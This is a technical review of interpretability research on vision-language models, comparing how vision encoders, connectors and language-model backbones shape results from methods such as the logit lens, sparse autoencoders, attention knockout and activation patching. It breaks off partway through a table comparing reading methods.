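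Which encoder layer the VLM uses matters too. LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch vectors from layer 23 of CLIP's 24 layers. CLIP's loss uses the output at an extra position that summarises the image, so the last layer's outputs at the patch positions don't affect the loss. *Seeing Before Answering* (2026) cites work in which intermediate or shallower layers worked better than the usual choice for some tasks. Two VLMs with identical CLIP weights can therefore pass different information to their backbones if they use different layers.

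### Separating the objective from the amount of data

The ICLR Blogposts review does not explain why CLIP and SigLIP have an advantage over image-only encoders. Part of the reason may be the amount of training data. Counting repeats, CLIP was trained on 12.8 billion images, while DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, was trained on 384 million.

To remove this confound, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP and a DINO from scratch in *Data or Language Supervision*, using the same architecture and the same number of passes through the same 10 million images. Linear classifiers on top of the two encoders did about equally well on ImageNet, a standard object recognition test (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), but CLIP led by 74.7% to 54.1% on recognising car models.

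Pairs of images that CLIP placed close together but DINO did not tended to share an object or printed text. Pairs that only DINO placed close together tended to share colours or style. For example, CLIP might place an image of a black cat on red cloth near one of a white cat, while DINO might place it near another dark shape on red cloth.

Next, they put the CLIP and DINO encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and trained both VLMs identically. The two VLMs' scores differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. On reading text in images, CLIP scored 47.5% and DINO 40.0%. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered average accuracy from 41.4% to 40.8%.

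Much of CLIP's usual lead may therefore come from its data, although its advantage at reading text seems to come from the captions. Ten million images is a small training set by current standards, and both models scored around 33% on documents and charts, so they may have been too weak to show a difference. The experiment also compared only the models' answers, not their internal mechanisms.

### Whether the cat stays at the cat's patches

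For evidence from inside the language model, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, built LLaVA-style models with a frozen encoder, a frozen backbone and a trainable linear connector. Each backbone already had SAEs trained on text, with a label for each feature. They trained the connector with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\lVert \text{SAE}_\ell(h^{(\ell)}) - h^{(\ell)} \rVert^2,$$

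where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $h^{(\ell)}$ stands for the visual tokens' activations at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the first five layers. The second term penalises visual tokens that the text features can't reconstruct. After this training, researchers can interpret an image patch with the existing text labels.

They used this to measure localisation on 380 photographs. At each layer they took the three most active features and kept those whose labels named an object in the photograph. They then checked whether the visual token that most activated each feature was inside the box around that object. In the running example, the token that most activates the "cat" feature should be on the cat.

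They also steered the models. To replace a cat with a dog, they added the text SAE's direction for "dog" to the tokens inside the cat's box, and to remove the cat, they subtracted the direction for "cat". A language model scored the resulting description 2 if the change worked and the rest of the description stayed accurate, 1 if the change worked but the description contained invented details, and 0 if the change failed. The steering scores below are averages over 100 images with the Gemma-2-2B backbone. I-JEPA is a third encoder, which learns to predict the representation of hidden image regions from visible ones.

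| Encoder | Localisation, Gemma-2-2B | Localisation, Gemma-2-9B | Localisation, Llama-3.1-8B | Removal score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Removal failed in 4 of 100 images with DINOv2 and in 78 with CLIP. All three encoders used 224 × 224 images and 256 patches, so resolution can't explain the gap. Kravets and colleagues also report improvements of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement, but these compare their DINOv2 model with earlier methods that train SAEs on CLIP's own activations. These figures therefore combine the effects of the encoder and the method.

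DINOv2's steering advantage also depends on the extra loss term. Without it, DINOv2 scored 0.22 on removal and 0.06 on replacement, below CLIP's 0.46 and 0.38, so an ordinary LLaVA-style model with DINOv2 might not be easier to steer than one with CLIP.

CLIP seems to retain some spatial information. It was frozen, so its patch vectors were identical with all three backbones, yet localisation rose from 0.201 to 0.642 with Gemma-2-9B. *Sophon* (2026) trained linear probes to read spatial directions such as left or right from frozen encoders. DINOv2 and SigLIP both reached about 85%, the same as CLIP, and their spatial information was concentrated in layers 11 to 20. A direction probe can succeed wherever the encoder stores the relation, but the localisation test requires the strongest "cat" signal to be on the cat.

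CLIP may collect information about the whole image in a few positions. Consistent with this, Kravets and colleagues found that the strongest activations across all layers came from about five different tokens per image with CLIP, compared with about nine with DINOv2.

### When the language model does the encoder's work

A VLM does not necessarily inherit its encoder's weaknesses, because the backbone also processes the patch vectors. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala et al., 2025) tested how much the backbone can compensate for them. The main models, LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and BakLLaVA (which has a Mistral 7B backbone), all use the same CLIP encoder.

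The task was to identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, which are often hard to recognise without the rest of the body. The dataset had 2,840 such regions in 567 photographs. At each patch of a region, the researchers applied the logit lens and found the rank of the correct word among all entries in the vocabulary $V$. They converted it to a score,

$$r = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log |V|},$$

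and kept the best patch. With Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000 entries, a score of 0.9 means that the word came in about third place. LLaVA 13B scored between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the type of animal.

These scores don't necessarily conflict with CLIP's poor localisation above, because this test only checks whether "ear" is readable at the ear's patches, and it could be even more readable elsewhere. The setups also differ, since LLaVA's training updates the backbone, which Kravets and colleagues kept frozen.

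The researchers then used attention knockout to cut the region off from the rest of the image. Scores fell slightly when they did this only in the backbone, and sharply when they did it in both the encoder and the backbone. When they blocked attention only in the encoder, the backbone recovered most of the loss, with the strongest recovery in LLaVA 13B.

The third result shows that the backbone can combine information from different patches when CLIP hasn't done so, although the first result alone would suggest that it only reads information CLIP has already extracted. Knockout in the backbone therefore measures the backbone's contribution with one particular encoder, and that contribution could be much larger with a weaker encoder.

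When Takishita and colleagues blocked attention in only the last six of CLIP's 24 layers, LLaVA 13B recovered almost completely, but the two 7B models did not. The more layers they blocked, the later the part names became readable in the backbone. Blocking the last 18 layers was almost as harmful as blocking all 24. This seems to suggest that layers 7 to 18 do the visual work that the backbone can't replace, although the researchers attribute that work to the first six layers.

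Causal attention limits the repair because a patch can only draw on patches above it or to its left in the same row. The results from damaging CLIP may also not apply to encoders trained with a different objective. In the experiment by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the backbone did not make up for DINO's weakness at reading text, even after training with DINO's vectors.

Even within one model, recognition occurs at different layers for different objects. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of several objects. The tokens on a plate were uninformative until the middle layers, while "hat" and "bowl" ranked at the top in the earliest layers.

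### What happens to SigLIP inside a VLM

LLaVA-OneVision's developers continued to train its SigLIP encoder with the rest of the VLM. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) compares the original SigLIP with the tuned version on six tasks. Four are segmentation tasks, which involve identifying the patches that belong to an object. The other two are correspondence tasks, which involve finding the same point or object in another picture or video frame, such as the left ear of two different cats.

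They ran the same tests on the backbone's value vectors, the products $W_V h_j$ that text positions receive when they attend to image position $j$. The last column gives the best result from any layer and head.

| Task | Original SigLIP | Tuned SigLIP, after the connector | Best value vectors in the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground segmentation | 27.3 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Co-segmentation across images | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
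| Segmentation by class name | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Segmentation from a description | 61.7 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Matching points between images | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
| Following objects through video | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

The original SigLIP did better than the tuned version on all six tasks. The backbone improved on its input but stayed below the original on the first three tasks. Liu, Kamath and colleagues interpret this as information lost in fine-tuning, but they measured the tuned version after the connector and the original before any connector, so the connector could have caused some or all of the loss. The last column also has an advantage because it reports the best of 112 sets of value vectors (four in each of 28 layers).

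On average, segmentation performance rose through the first half of the backbone, peaked at layers 14 and 15, and then fell steeply. Some individual segmentation tasks peaked later, at layers 17 and 18. Correspondence performance improved sharply in layers 7 to 10 and then declined. Segmentation performance rose and fell similarly in Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT, which use different encoders, so this pattern is probably due more to the backbone than to the encoder.

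Better visual information doesn't guarantee better answers. In 33.3% of the questions on an art-style matching test, the model answered incorrectly even though its value vectors identified the correct image.

Some visual information in the backbone seems to be harmful. Some image keys (the vectors $W_K h_j$) barely change from one picture to the next. Blocking text positions from attending to these keys in the last ten layers raised scores on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there, from 78.1 to 81.2 in LLaVA-OneVision and from 87.9 to 89.2 in Qwen2.5-VL. The same intervention in the middle layers lowered scores by 0.2 points in LLaVA-OneVision and 5.5 in Qwen2.5-VL, so only the late-layer result transferred between the two models.

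### Which findings depend on the encoder

Claims about what a particular patch represents are the most likely to fail when the encoder changes. A researcher who blocks the patches showing a cat assumes that they contain the information about the cat. That is reasonable for the DINOv2 models of Kravets and colleagues, but with CLIP and Gemma-2-2B the strongest signal was usually outside the object's patches. Claims about the layer at which a model recognises an object may also fail, since a weaker encoder can cause recognition to happen in a later layer of the backbone.

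Other findings depend more on the language model backbone. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) used text SAEs to find that visual tokens come to resemble text in late layers. Kravets and colleagues reproduced this late convergence in Gemma with ordinary connector training, but found that it never happened in Llama-3.1-8B.

It is unclear whether DINOv2 localises better because of its training objective. The released DINOv2 and CLIP also differ in their training data, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who controlled for data, did not measure localisation inside the backbone. Running the localisation test on their matched pair of encoders would help to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. For SigLIP, measuring the information in the fine-tuned encoder, before the connector, would show how much fine-tuning itself removes. The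 effect of discrete codes is harder to isolate because Chameleon differs from LLaVA in its backbone and training as well as its tokeniser.

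## How image information enters the language model

The connector determines how many of the vision encoder's vectors reach the backbone, in what form and at which layers. It therefore also determines where a researcher has to intervene to study the image's influence on an answer. In *Paying More Attention to Image*, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) sort the connectors of adapter-type models by comparing the number of vectors the encoder outputs, $N$, with the number of visual tokens the connector produces from them, $M$. A linear layer or MLP has $M = N$, while a resampler has $M < N$. This comparison doesn't apply to cross-attention models because none of their image vectors enter the text sequence.

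### Patches, groups of patches and learned queries

LLaVA-1.5's MLP turns 576 patch vectors into 576 visual tokens in the same order, so each visual token corresponds to one patch of the image. With 24 patches to a row, token 300 corresponds to the patch in row 13, column 12. If an attention head gives token 300 a high weight, a researcher can mark that patch on the image. But the relevant information may not be in that part of the image, because CLIP often stores information about an object outside the object's patches.

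The Qwen VLMs keep the grid but make it coarser by merging four neighbouring patches into one token:

$$p_k = \text{MLP}([v_a; v_b; v_c; v_d]).$$

A high attention weight now marks a 2 × 2 block of patches. If the block spans the edge between the cat and the mat, the attention map can't show which of the two the head drew information from. Attention knockout has the same limit, because blocking the token blocks all four patches.

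A resampler such as the Q-Former in InstructBLIP gives up the grid. It has $M$ learned query vectors $q_1, \dots, q_M$, and each one collects a weighted average over all the patches. For a single attention head, this is

$$p_m = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{mi}\, W_V v_i, \qquad r_{mi} = \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_m \cdot W_K v_i}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

One of InstructBLIP's 32 image tokens might draw on a cat's ear, a mat and a wall in one photograph, and on quite different places in the next. Knowing that a backbone head attends to that token therefore doesn't identify a region of the image. To estimate the region, a researcher can combine the backbone's attention weights $a_{jm}$ with the resampler's weights $r_{mi}$ by computing $\sum_m a_{jm} r_{mi}$ for each patch $i$. The result is approximate because a Q-Former has several layers and its queries exchange information with one another.

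Some interventions work with both kinds of connector but need different settings. To make VLMs invent fewer objects, Liu, Zheng and Chen increased the attention from generated words to the image. They replaced each visual token's attention score $s$ (the number before the softmax) with $s + \alpha |s|$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for LLaVA and 0.6 for Shikra, which both use one token per patch. They used 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which has a resampler and far fewer visual tokens.

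A resampler can also keep the grid if each query has a fixed place in it. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's Granite Vision 4.1, whose Q-Formers output a 12 × 12 grid. So researchers should check how the queries relate to the image before ruling out attention maps.

### Cross-attention layers

DeepMind's Flamingo, from 2022, introduced the design that Llama 3.2 Vision follows. In its added cross-attention layers, a text position $j$ provides the query, and the image vectors provide only keys and values:

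$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \tanh(g) \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ji}\, W_O W_V v_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ji} = 1.$$

The gate $g$ is a learned number. In Flamingo it starts at zero, so at first the model produces the same output as the text model alone, and the developers can leave the text model frozen.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, report that Llama 3.2 Vision uses 1,601 image vectors for a 384 × 384 picture and up to 6,404 for larger ones. An adapter-type model would have to process all of these in every layer. In Llama 3.2 Vision, only the cross-attention layers use them, and the vectors don't change between layers. An image patch, such as the one showing the cat's ear, therefore has no residual stream in the backbone to which a researcher could apply the logit lens. They could apply it to the text positions instead,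 or to $W_O W_V v_i$, which is what the patch would add to a text position.

The two kinds of attention are closer than this suggests. Kuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models*, showed that when a text position in a LLaVA-style model attends to a sequence of visual tokens $V$ and text tokens $T$, the result splits exactly into two parts:

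$$\text{Attn}(t, [V, T]) = \alpha_V\, \text{Attn}(t, V) + (1 - \alpha_V)\, \text{Attn}(t, T).$$

The first part is cross-attention from text to image. Its weight depends on how well the query matches the keys on each side:

$$\alpha_V = \sigma(S_V - S_T), \qquad S_V = \log \sum_{i \in V} e^{q_t \cdot k_i}, \qquad S_T = \log \sum_{i \in T} e^{q_t \cdot k_i},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. So a LLaVA head already performs cross-attention, and it can turn it down to almost nothing when the image is irrelevant to the current word. Flamingo's gate is the same for every input, and the weights $c_{ji}$ always sum to 1 over the image. A cross-attention head with nothing to collect must still put its weight on some image vector. This could affect what its attention maps look like, even if the model processes images in much the same way.

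Self-attention also lets visual tokens draw on one another. Kuo and colleagues modified a model so that each visual token attended only to itself and text-to-image attention had no position information. They trained it and an ordinary model with the same SigLIP encoder, Mistral 7B backbone and data. The modified model scored higher on VQAv2 (82.9% against 80.3%) and on GQA, another test of questions about photographs (64.4% against 61.8%). Mixing information between patches inside the backbone therefore seems largely redundant when the encoder is intact. Kuo and colleagues compared only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the two models' attention heads have different functions.

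### Entry at several depths

Qwen3-VL's DeepStack mechanism supplies image information in deeper layers as well as at the input. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes each through its own merger $m_\ell$, and adds the results to the visual positions in the first three backbone layers:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + m_\ell\big(v^{(s_\ell)}\big)_i, \qquad \ell = 1, 2, 3,$$

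where $s_\ell$ is the encoder level. The sequence stays the same length. The original DeepStack model from 2024 used this mechanism to add detail. For a square photograph, its input receives 576 tokens from a 336-pixel view, and the first four layers add four groups of 576 tokens from a 672-pixel version.

Du and colleagues call the input the main entry and the deeper entry points the later entries. To test which determines the answer, they made 128 pairs of images from 64 photographs. The images in each pair differ only in the colour of one object, which is red in the first and blue in the second. They supplied the blue object through only the main entry or only the later entries, kept the red one everywhere else, and asked for the object's colour. In a separate test on GQA questions about object attributes, they set all the features of one entry to zero.

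| Model | Answers that turn blue when only main changes | Answers that turn blue when only later entries change | GQA accuracy, intact | Later entries zeroed | Main entry zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepStack (7B) | 5% | 63% | 79.50% | 77.85% | 76.05% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 0% | 72.50% | 72.20% | 54.45% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74% | 0% | 72.75% | 71.90% | 67.60% |

The original DeepStack model and Qwen3-VL have the same type of connector, but the original DeepStack model follows the later entries and Qwen3-VL follows the main one. Two Cosmos3 models, further trained from Qwen3-VL, also follow the main entry, while Granite Vision leans slightly towards the later ones. The models differ in what the later entries contain, how many there are and how they were trained, and Du and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences causes the reversal.

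Even so, the later entries do affect Qwen3-VL. In a test with synthetic shapes, later features with the wrong stripe direction changed 20% of the 32B model's answers when the main image was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without a conflict, the model answered every question correctly in both conditions, so its accuracy did not reveal this difference.

This complicates activation patching. If a researcher patches clean visual tokens into the input of Qwen3-VL, the first three layers still add features from the corrupted image. Patching the visual positions after layer 3 restores both sources but can't separate their effects. Results also depend on the replacement value. When Du and colleagues replaced DeepStack's main entry with zeros, accuracy was 76.05%, but when they used the entry's average over 48 images, it was 29.35%. For Granite Vision, switching from zeros to the average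 raised accuracy from 11.66% to 69.77%.

### Which methods apply to which connector

| Connector | Example | Visual tokens in the text sequence | What an attention weight points to | Logit lens on the image | Where to block attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or MLP | LLaVA-1.5 | One per patch (576) | One patch | Works at each patch | From text positions to visual positions in the backbone |
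| Patch merging | Qwen2.5-VL | One per 2 × 2 block | Four patches | Works at each block | Same, but only for whole blocks |
| Resampler | InstructBLIP | Fixed number (32) | A learned query, not a region | Returns words, but without a location | In the backbone for a query, in the resampler for a region |
| Cross-attention layers | BLIP, Llama 3.2 Vision | None | One image vector | Undefined, can only be applied to text positions or to what a patch adds to them | In the cross-attention layers |
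| Several entries | Qwen3-VL | One per 2 × 2 block, with more features added in layers 1 to 3 | Four patches | Works, but early layers mix several sources | As for patch merging; to remove the image itself, change every entry |

To block the whole image in a cross-attention model, researchers have to remove the cross-attention layer's output, because its heads have only visual tokens to attend to. In LLaVA, a head that can't attend to visual tokens shifts its attention weight to the text. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) removed cross-attention outputs in the 90B version of Llama 3.2 Vision, which kept its full performance with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 active.

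Probes and sparse autoencoders only need activations, so they work with every connector. In a cross-attention model, however, the representation of an image patch stays the same through the backbone, so researchers have no changes to study with these methods.

### How noise moved the important layers in BLIP

Two studies of BLIP show how much activation patching can depend on the type of corruption. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted activation patching from text models. They used colour questions, such as "What is the color of the animal?", because BLIP answered 80% of these correctly but only 3% of counting questions. To corrupt an image, they multiplied all 577 of its vectors by random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. They then restored the clean activation at one layer and one word at a time and measured how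 much of the correct answer's probability came back.

On average over 200 questions, restoring activations helped noticeably only in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process image and text separately until the end, or that the final layers might override earlier ones that also contribute.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) replaced the noise with semantic pairs of natural images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass (clean) and a goat lying on grass (corrupted). When BLIP's MLPs were patched, the semantic pairs showed large effects in the middle layers, whereas noise on the same dataset again highlighted only the last layer. LLaVA-1.5 showed the same pattern.

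A photograph of a goat may differ from the clean image in its background too. To control for this, the researchers also made corrupted images by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to redraw only part of the clean picture. The results closely resembled those from the natural pairs.

The late-layer result in the first study therefore seems to reflect the noise rather than BLIP's design. One possible reason is that text positions attend to the image in layer after layer. If a researcher restores an activation in layer 5, layers 6 to 11 still attend to the corrupted image. A goat image adds evidence for a different answer, but heavy noise adds vectors unlike any from training, which could overwhelm the restored activation.

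Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the semantic pairs partly because earlier work on text models also found that middle layers matter. This is reasonable, but it means their result is not fully independent evidence that VLMs and text models are alike in this respect.

### Grounding heads in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5

The main aim of NOTICE, as Golovanevsky and colleagues call their method, was to compare attention heads. They patched cross-attention heads in BLIP and self-attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B on three tasks, each with two possible answers:

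- identifying a subject, verb or object, such as a puppy or a goat (SVO-Probes)
- identifying the state of an object, such as a modern or an ancient building (MIT-States)
- identifying the emotion on a face (Facial Expressions).

The study used 500 examples per task, all of which BLIP had answered correctly, and balanced the order of the answers. BLIP got only 16% of the SVO-Probes questions right under the study's strict scoring, so the results for that task describe a small part of its behaviour. Besides using the image pairs, the study corrupted the text by replacing both answers in the question with wrong ones of the same token length.

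An attention head's effect was how much restoring that head alone changed the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. A head counted as universal if its effect was more than two standard deviations above the average in all three tasks. The function of each universal head was inferred from the image patches it attended to.

| Model | Heads | Which corruption reveals them | Function |
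|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Layer 3, head 0 | Image and text | Object detection: links a word to the matching patches, or an emotion to the mouth |
| BLIP | Layer 5, head 3 | Image | Object suppression: attends away from the named object; suppresses outliers in the face task |
| BLIP | Layer 0, head 11 | Text | Outlier suppression |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Six or seven heads in layers 16 to 31 (the paper's counts differ) | Image and text | Outlier suppression |
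| LLaVA-1.5 | 12 heads in layers 14 to 20 | Image | Not shown |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two heads in layers 22 and 29 | Text | Not shown |

A head that suppresses outliers takes attention from a few uninformative patches and spreads it evenly over the rest of the image. Golovanevsky and colleagues concluded that cross-attention heads in BLIP perform image grounding (linking words to the right part of an image), but self-attention heads in LLaVA do not.

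The table shows one weakness of this conclusion. The paper examined every universal head in BLIP, but for LLaVA it showed attention patterns only for heads that mattered under both corruptions. Grounding heads could easily be among the 12 LLaVA heads that mattered only when the image changed, since one would expect those heads to read the image.

NOTICE also patched different positions in the two models. In BLIP, it patched the word for the correct answer, such as "puppy". In LLaVA, patching that word changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, so NOTICE used the marker that opens the model's turn, where some heads had effects as high as 0.4. It reports that LLaVA's heads connect neither position to the relevant image patches. But *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that removing one head at a time is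 not enough to identify the heads that carry image information into the text, because this function can be spread across several heads. NOTICE patched one head at a time, so it could have missed such heads in LLaVA.

Even if the contrast were real, it would not show that the type of attention is the cause, because the models also differ in other ways. BLIP has a 12-layer text encoder with 144 cross-attention heads, while LLaVA-1.5's backbone has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. BLIP's image encoder was first trained on ImageNet, and LLaVA's on CLIP's captions. The language models and training data also differ. A small model may have to use one head to find objects in every task, whereas a large one can divide the job among many heads, none of which would count as universal.

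### Grounding heads in self-attention models

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found grounding heads in ten self-attention VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same model that NOTICE examined. They gave each model an image and a description of one object in it, and recorded how much each head attended from the last text token to each patch. They selected heads by two criteria. The first was the total attention to the image, which had to be at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The second was how concentrated that attention was. They marked the patches with above-average attention, grouped adjacent ones into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$, and calculated the spatial entropy

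$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(C_i) \log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_j |C_j|}.$$

A single compact cluster has an entropy of 0, while many scattered clusters have a high entropy. Kang and colleagues counted how often each head was among the ten with the lowest entropy across 1,000 examples. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 was among the ten most often, followed by head 13 of the same layer.

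Neither criterion uses the object's true location, so a head could pass by always attending to the same corner. However, the attention of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the correct object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. Kang and colleagues combined the attention maps of just three heads to draw boxes around the described objects. On the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard test of this ability, 86.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's boxes were accurate enough to count as correct. Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to output boxes, scored 87.0%.

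The claim that LLaVA's self-attention heads don't perform grounding is therefore wrong if grounding means attending to the object that the text describes. NOTICE used the same criterion to identify BLIP's object detector. Neither of the two heads is on NOTICE's list of universal heads, but both are in layer 14, which contains two of the 12 image-only heads on that list.

Kang and colleagues did not remove or patch these heads in their main experiments, so LLaVA might not need them for its answers. *Counting Circuits* (2026) adds causal evidence from counting tasks. It ranked heads by how much removing them affects the answer, then looked at where the important ones attend. Some put more than half of their attention on the image and extract features of the relevant objects, but don't encode the number itself. Other heads, which attend less to the image, contain the count. These heads divide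 their attention between image and text tokens, as in LLaVA, so heads in such a model can both attend to relevant objects and influence the answer.

Grounding heads may be common in self-attention models with different backbones. Kang and colleagues tested ten VLMs with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and found that using three heads worked best on average, although the total number of heads varied. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) reported that heads focusing on image tokens cluster in certain layers in VLMs built on Llama 2, Llama 3, Phi and Mistral. Those layers vary by model, so the heads' function seems to transfer between models, but not their location.

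This leaves a narrower contrast in NOTICE. Of the heads that matter in all three tasks under both types of corruption, one in BLIP links words to objects, while those in LLaVA-1.5 suppress outliers. To find out whether cross-attention causes this difference, researchers would need to train both designs with the same encoder, backbone and data, then use the same tests to select heads in each.

### Attention patterns in Llama 3.2 Vision

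BLIP is small and old, so Llama 3.2 Vision is a better indication of how cross-attention works in a modern VLM. Lee and colleagues added up Llama 3.2 Vision's attention weights over all heads and found that a small set of image vectors received most of the attention. The same vectors did so for every word of the text, and the pattern hardly changed from one cross-attention layer to the next. In the running example, the words "colour" and "cat" would draw on largely the same parts of the photograph.

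Summing attention over heads can hide grounding heads, which should attend to different places for different words, so this result doesn't rule them out. Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA's average attention map also looked uninformative, even though single heads located objects precisely.

Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that the heads in Llama 3.2 Vision attend to partly different image vectors. To make the 11B model faster, they let each head in the first cross-attention layer pick the 25% of image vectors to which it attended most, and deleted every vector that no head had picked. Between 62% and 73% of the vectors remained, depending on the test, compared with the 25% that would have remained if all the heads had picked the same ones.

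The deletions had little effect on accuracy. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, the model scored 72.6% with all the vectors and 71.4% with about 41% of them. Keeping a random half of them lowered the score to 67.0%, but keeping every second vector gave 71.8%. The vectors that attract attention therefore contain useful information, but much of it is also available elsewhere in the image.

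Other results from Llama 3.2 Vision match those from self-attention models. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) compared the 11B version with LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 on questions about scatter plots. They swapped the encoder's vectors at the plotted points between two plots and checked whether the answer changed to match. In all three models, this worked every time at the encoder's first layer but less often in deeper layers, because information about the points had spread to other patches. Probes could also read the correct coordinates from the encoder in all three models even when the answer was wrong, which suggests the errors arise when information passes from the encoder to the language model.

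These three VLMs differ in encoder, backbone and training data as well as connector, so any of these differences could have explained a disagreement between their results. Because their results agree, the problem is unlikely to be specific to either cross-attention or visual tokens in the text sequence.

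## Language models and the methods used to read them

After the connector, the language model backbone does the rest of the computation. Most of the tools for examining visual tokens also come from the backbone. The logit lens uses its unembedding matrix, and researchers train text SAEs on its activations. Replacing Vicuna with Qwen2 therefore changes both the model and the tools used to study it, and either change could explain a difference in the results.

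### What changes with the backbone

Depth is the simplest difference. Qwen2-7B has 28 layers, while Llama 3 8B and OLMo-7B (an open research model) have 32.

Vocabularies vary more, from 32,000 entries in Vicuna to about 128,000 in Llama 3 and about 152,000 in Qwen2. A larger vocabulary means more possible wrong answers for a lens that returns single entries, and many of these are scraps of code or words in other languages. Vocabularies also split words differently, so the logit lens may return a whole word with one backbone and only a fragment of it with another.

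Some backbones, such as Gemma 2 and the smaller Qwen2 models, use one table of vectors for both input embeddings and output scores. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B use separate tables. The input table represents the word that is present, and the output table is used to score possible next words. A visual token can therefore be close to "cat" in one table but not in the other.

Position encoding affects how attention heads locate patches in an image. LLaVA-1.5 numbers its visual tokens in a single sequence, like words, so the patch to the right of a given patch is 1 position away and the patch below it is 24 positions away. Qwen2-VL gives each visual token separate row and column numbers, so both neighbours are one step away. A head that locates the patch above by attending 24 positions back could exist in LLaVA-1.5 but would be of no use in Qwen2-VL.

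A backbone's training text determines which words and languages it has directions for. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 and found Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month" at some visual positions. A scoring rule that accepts only the English word would count these positions as failures.

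Replacing one backbone with another changes all these properties at once, so an experiment with several backbones can show that the backbone matters but not which property is responsible.

### One visual token, three readings

Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs by joining each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) to each of three backbones (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B). They trained only the connector, a three-layer MLP, on captions that averaged 167 words. Because the backbones stayed frozen, any resemblance between visual tokens and text must lie along directions that the backbone learned from text alone.

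They then read the visual tokens in three ways. Each method scores a visual token's activation $h_i^{(\ell')}$ against a list of reference vectors and returns the five best matches:

$$\text{embedding lens: } \cos(h_i^{(\ell')}, e_j), \qquad \text{logit lens: } h_i^{(\ell')} \cdot w_j, \qquad \text{LatentLens: } \cos(h_i^{(\ell')}, r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}).$$

Here $e_j$ is an entry's vector in the input embedding table and $w_j$ is its vector in the unembedding matrix. LatentLens, the new method, uses contextual vectors instead. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions through each backbone and stored the activations $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ of word $t$ in description $j$ at eight layers. The embedding of "clocks" is the same in every sentence, but its contextual vector in "stone tower with gold clocks" also contains some information about the tower and the gold. A visual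 token at layer $\ell'$ can match a stored vector from a different layer $\ell$.

GPT-5 judged the results. It received the five words and the image, with a red box around the visual token's patch and its eight neighbours. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, described a related concept, or named something elsewhere in the image. Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases and agreed with GPT-5 in 84.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

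This test is lenient, since "mat" would count as a success at a patch on the cat's ear. The score measures whether a token resembles language about the picture, but not whether the information is in the right place. In most successes, though, the word named something visible in the box.

| Reading method | OLMo-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | 34–62% | 20–50% | Under 20% |
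| Logit lens, lower layers | Under 25% | Under 25% | Under 25% |
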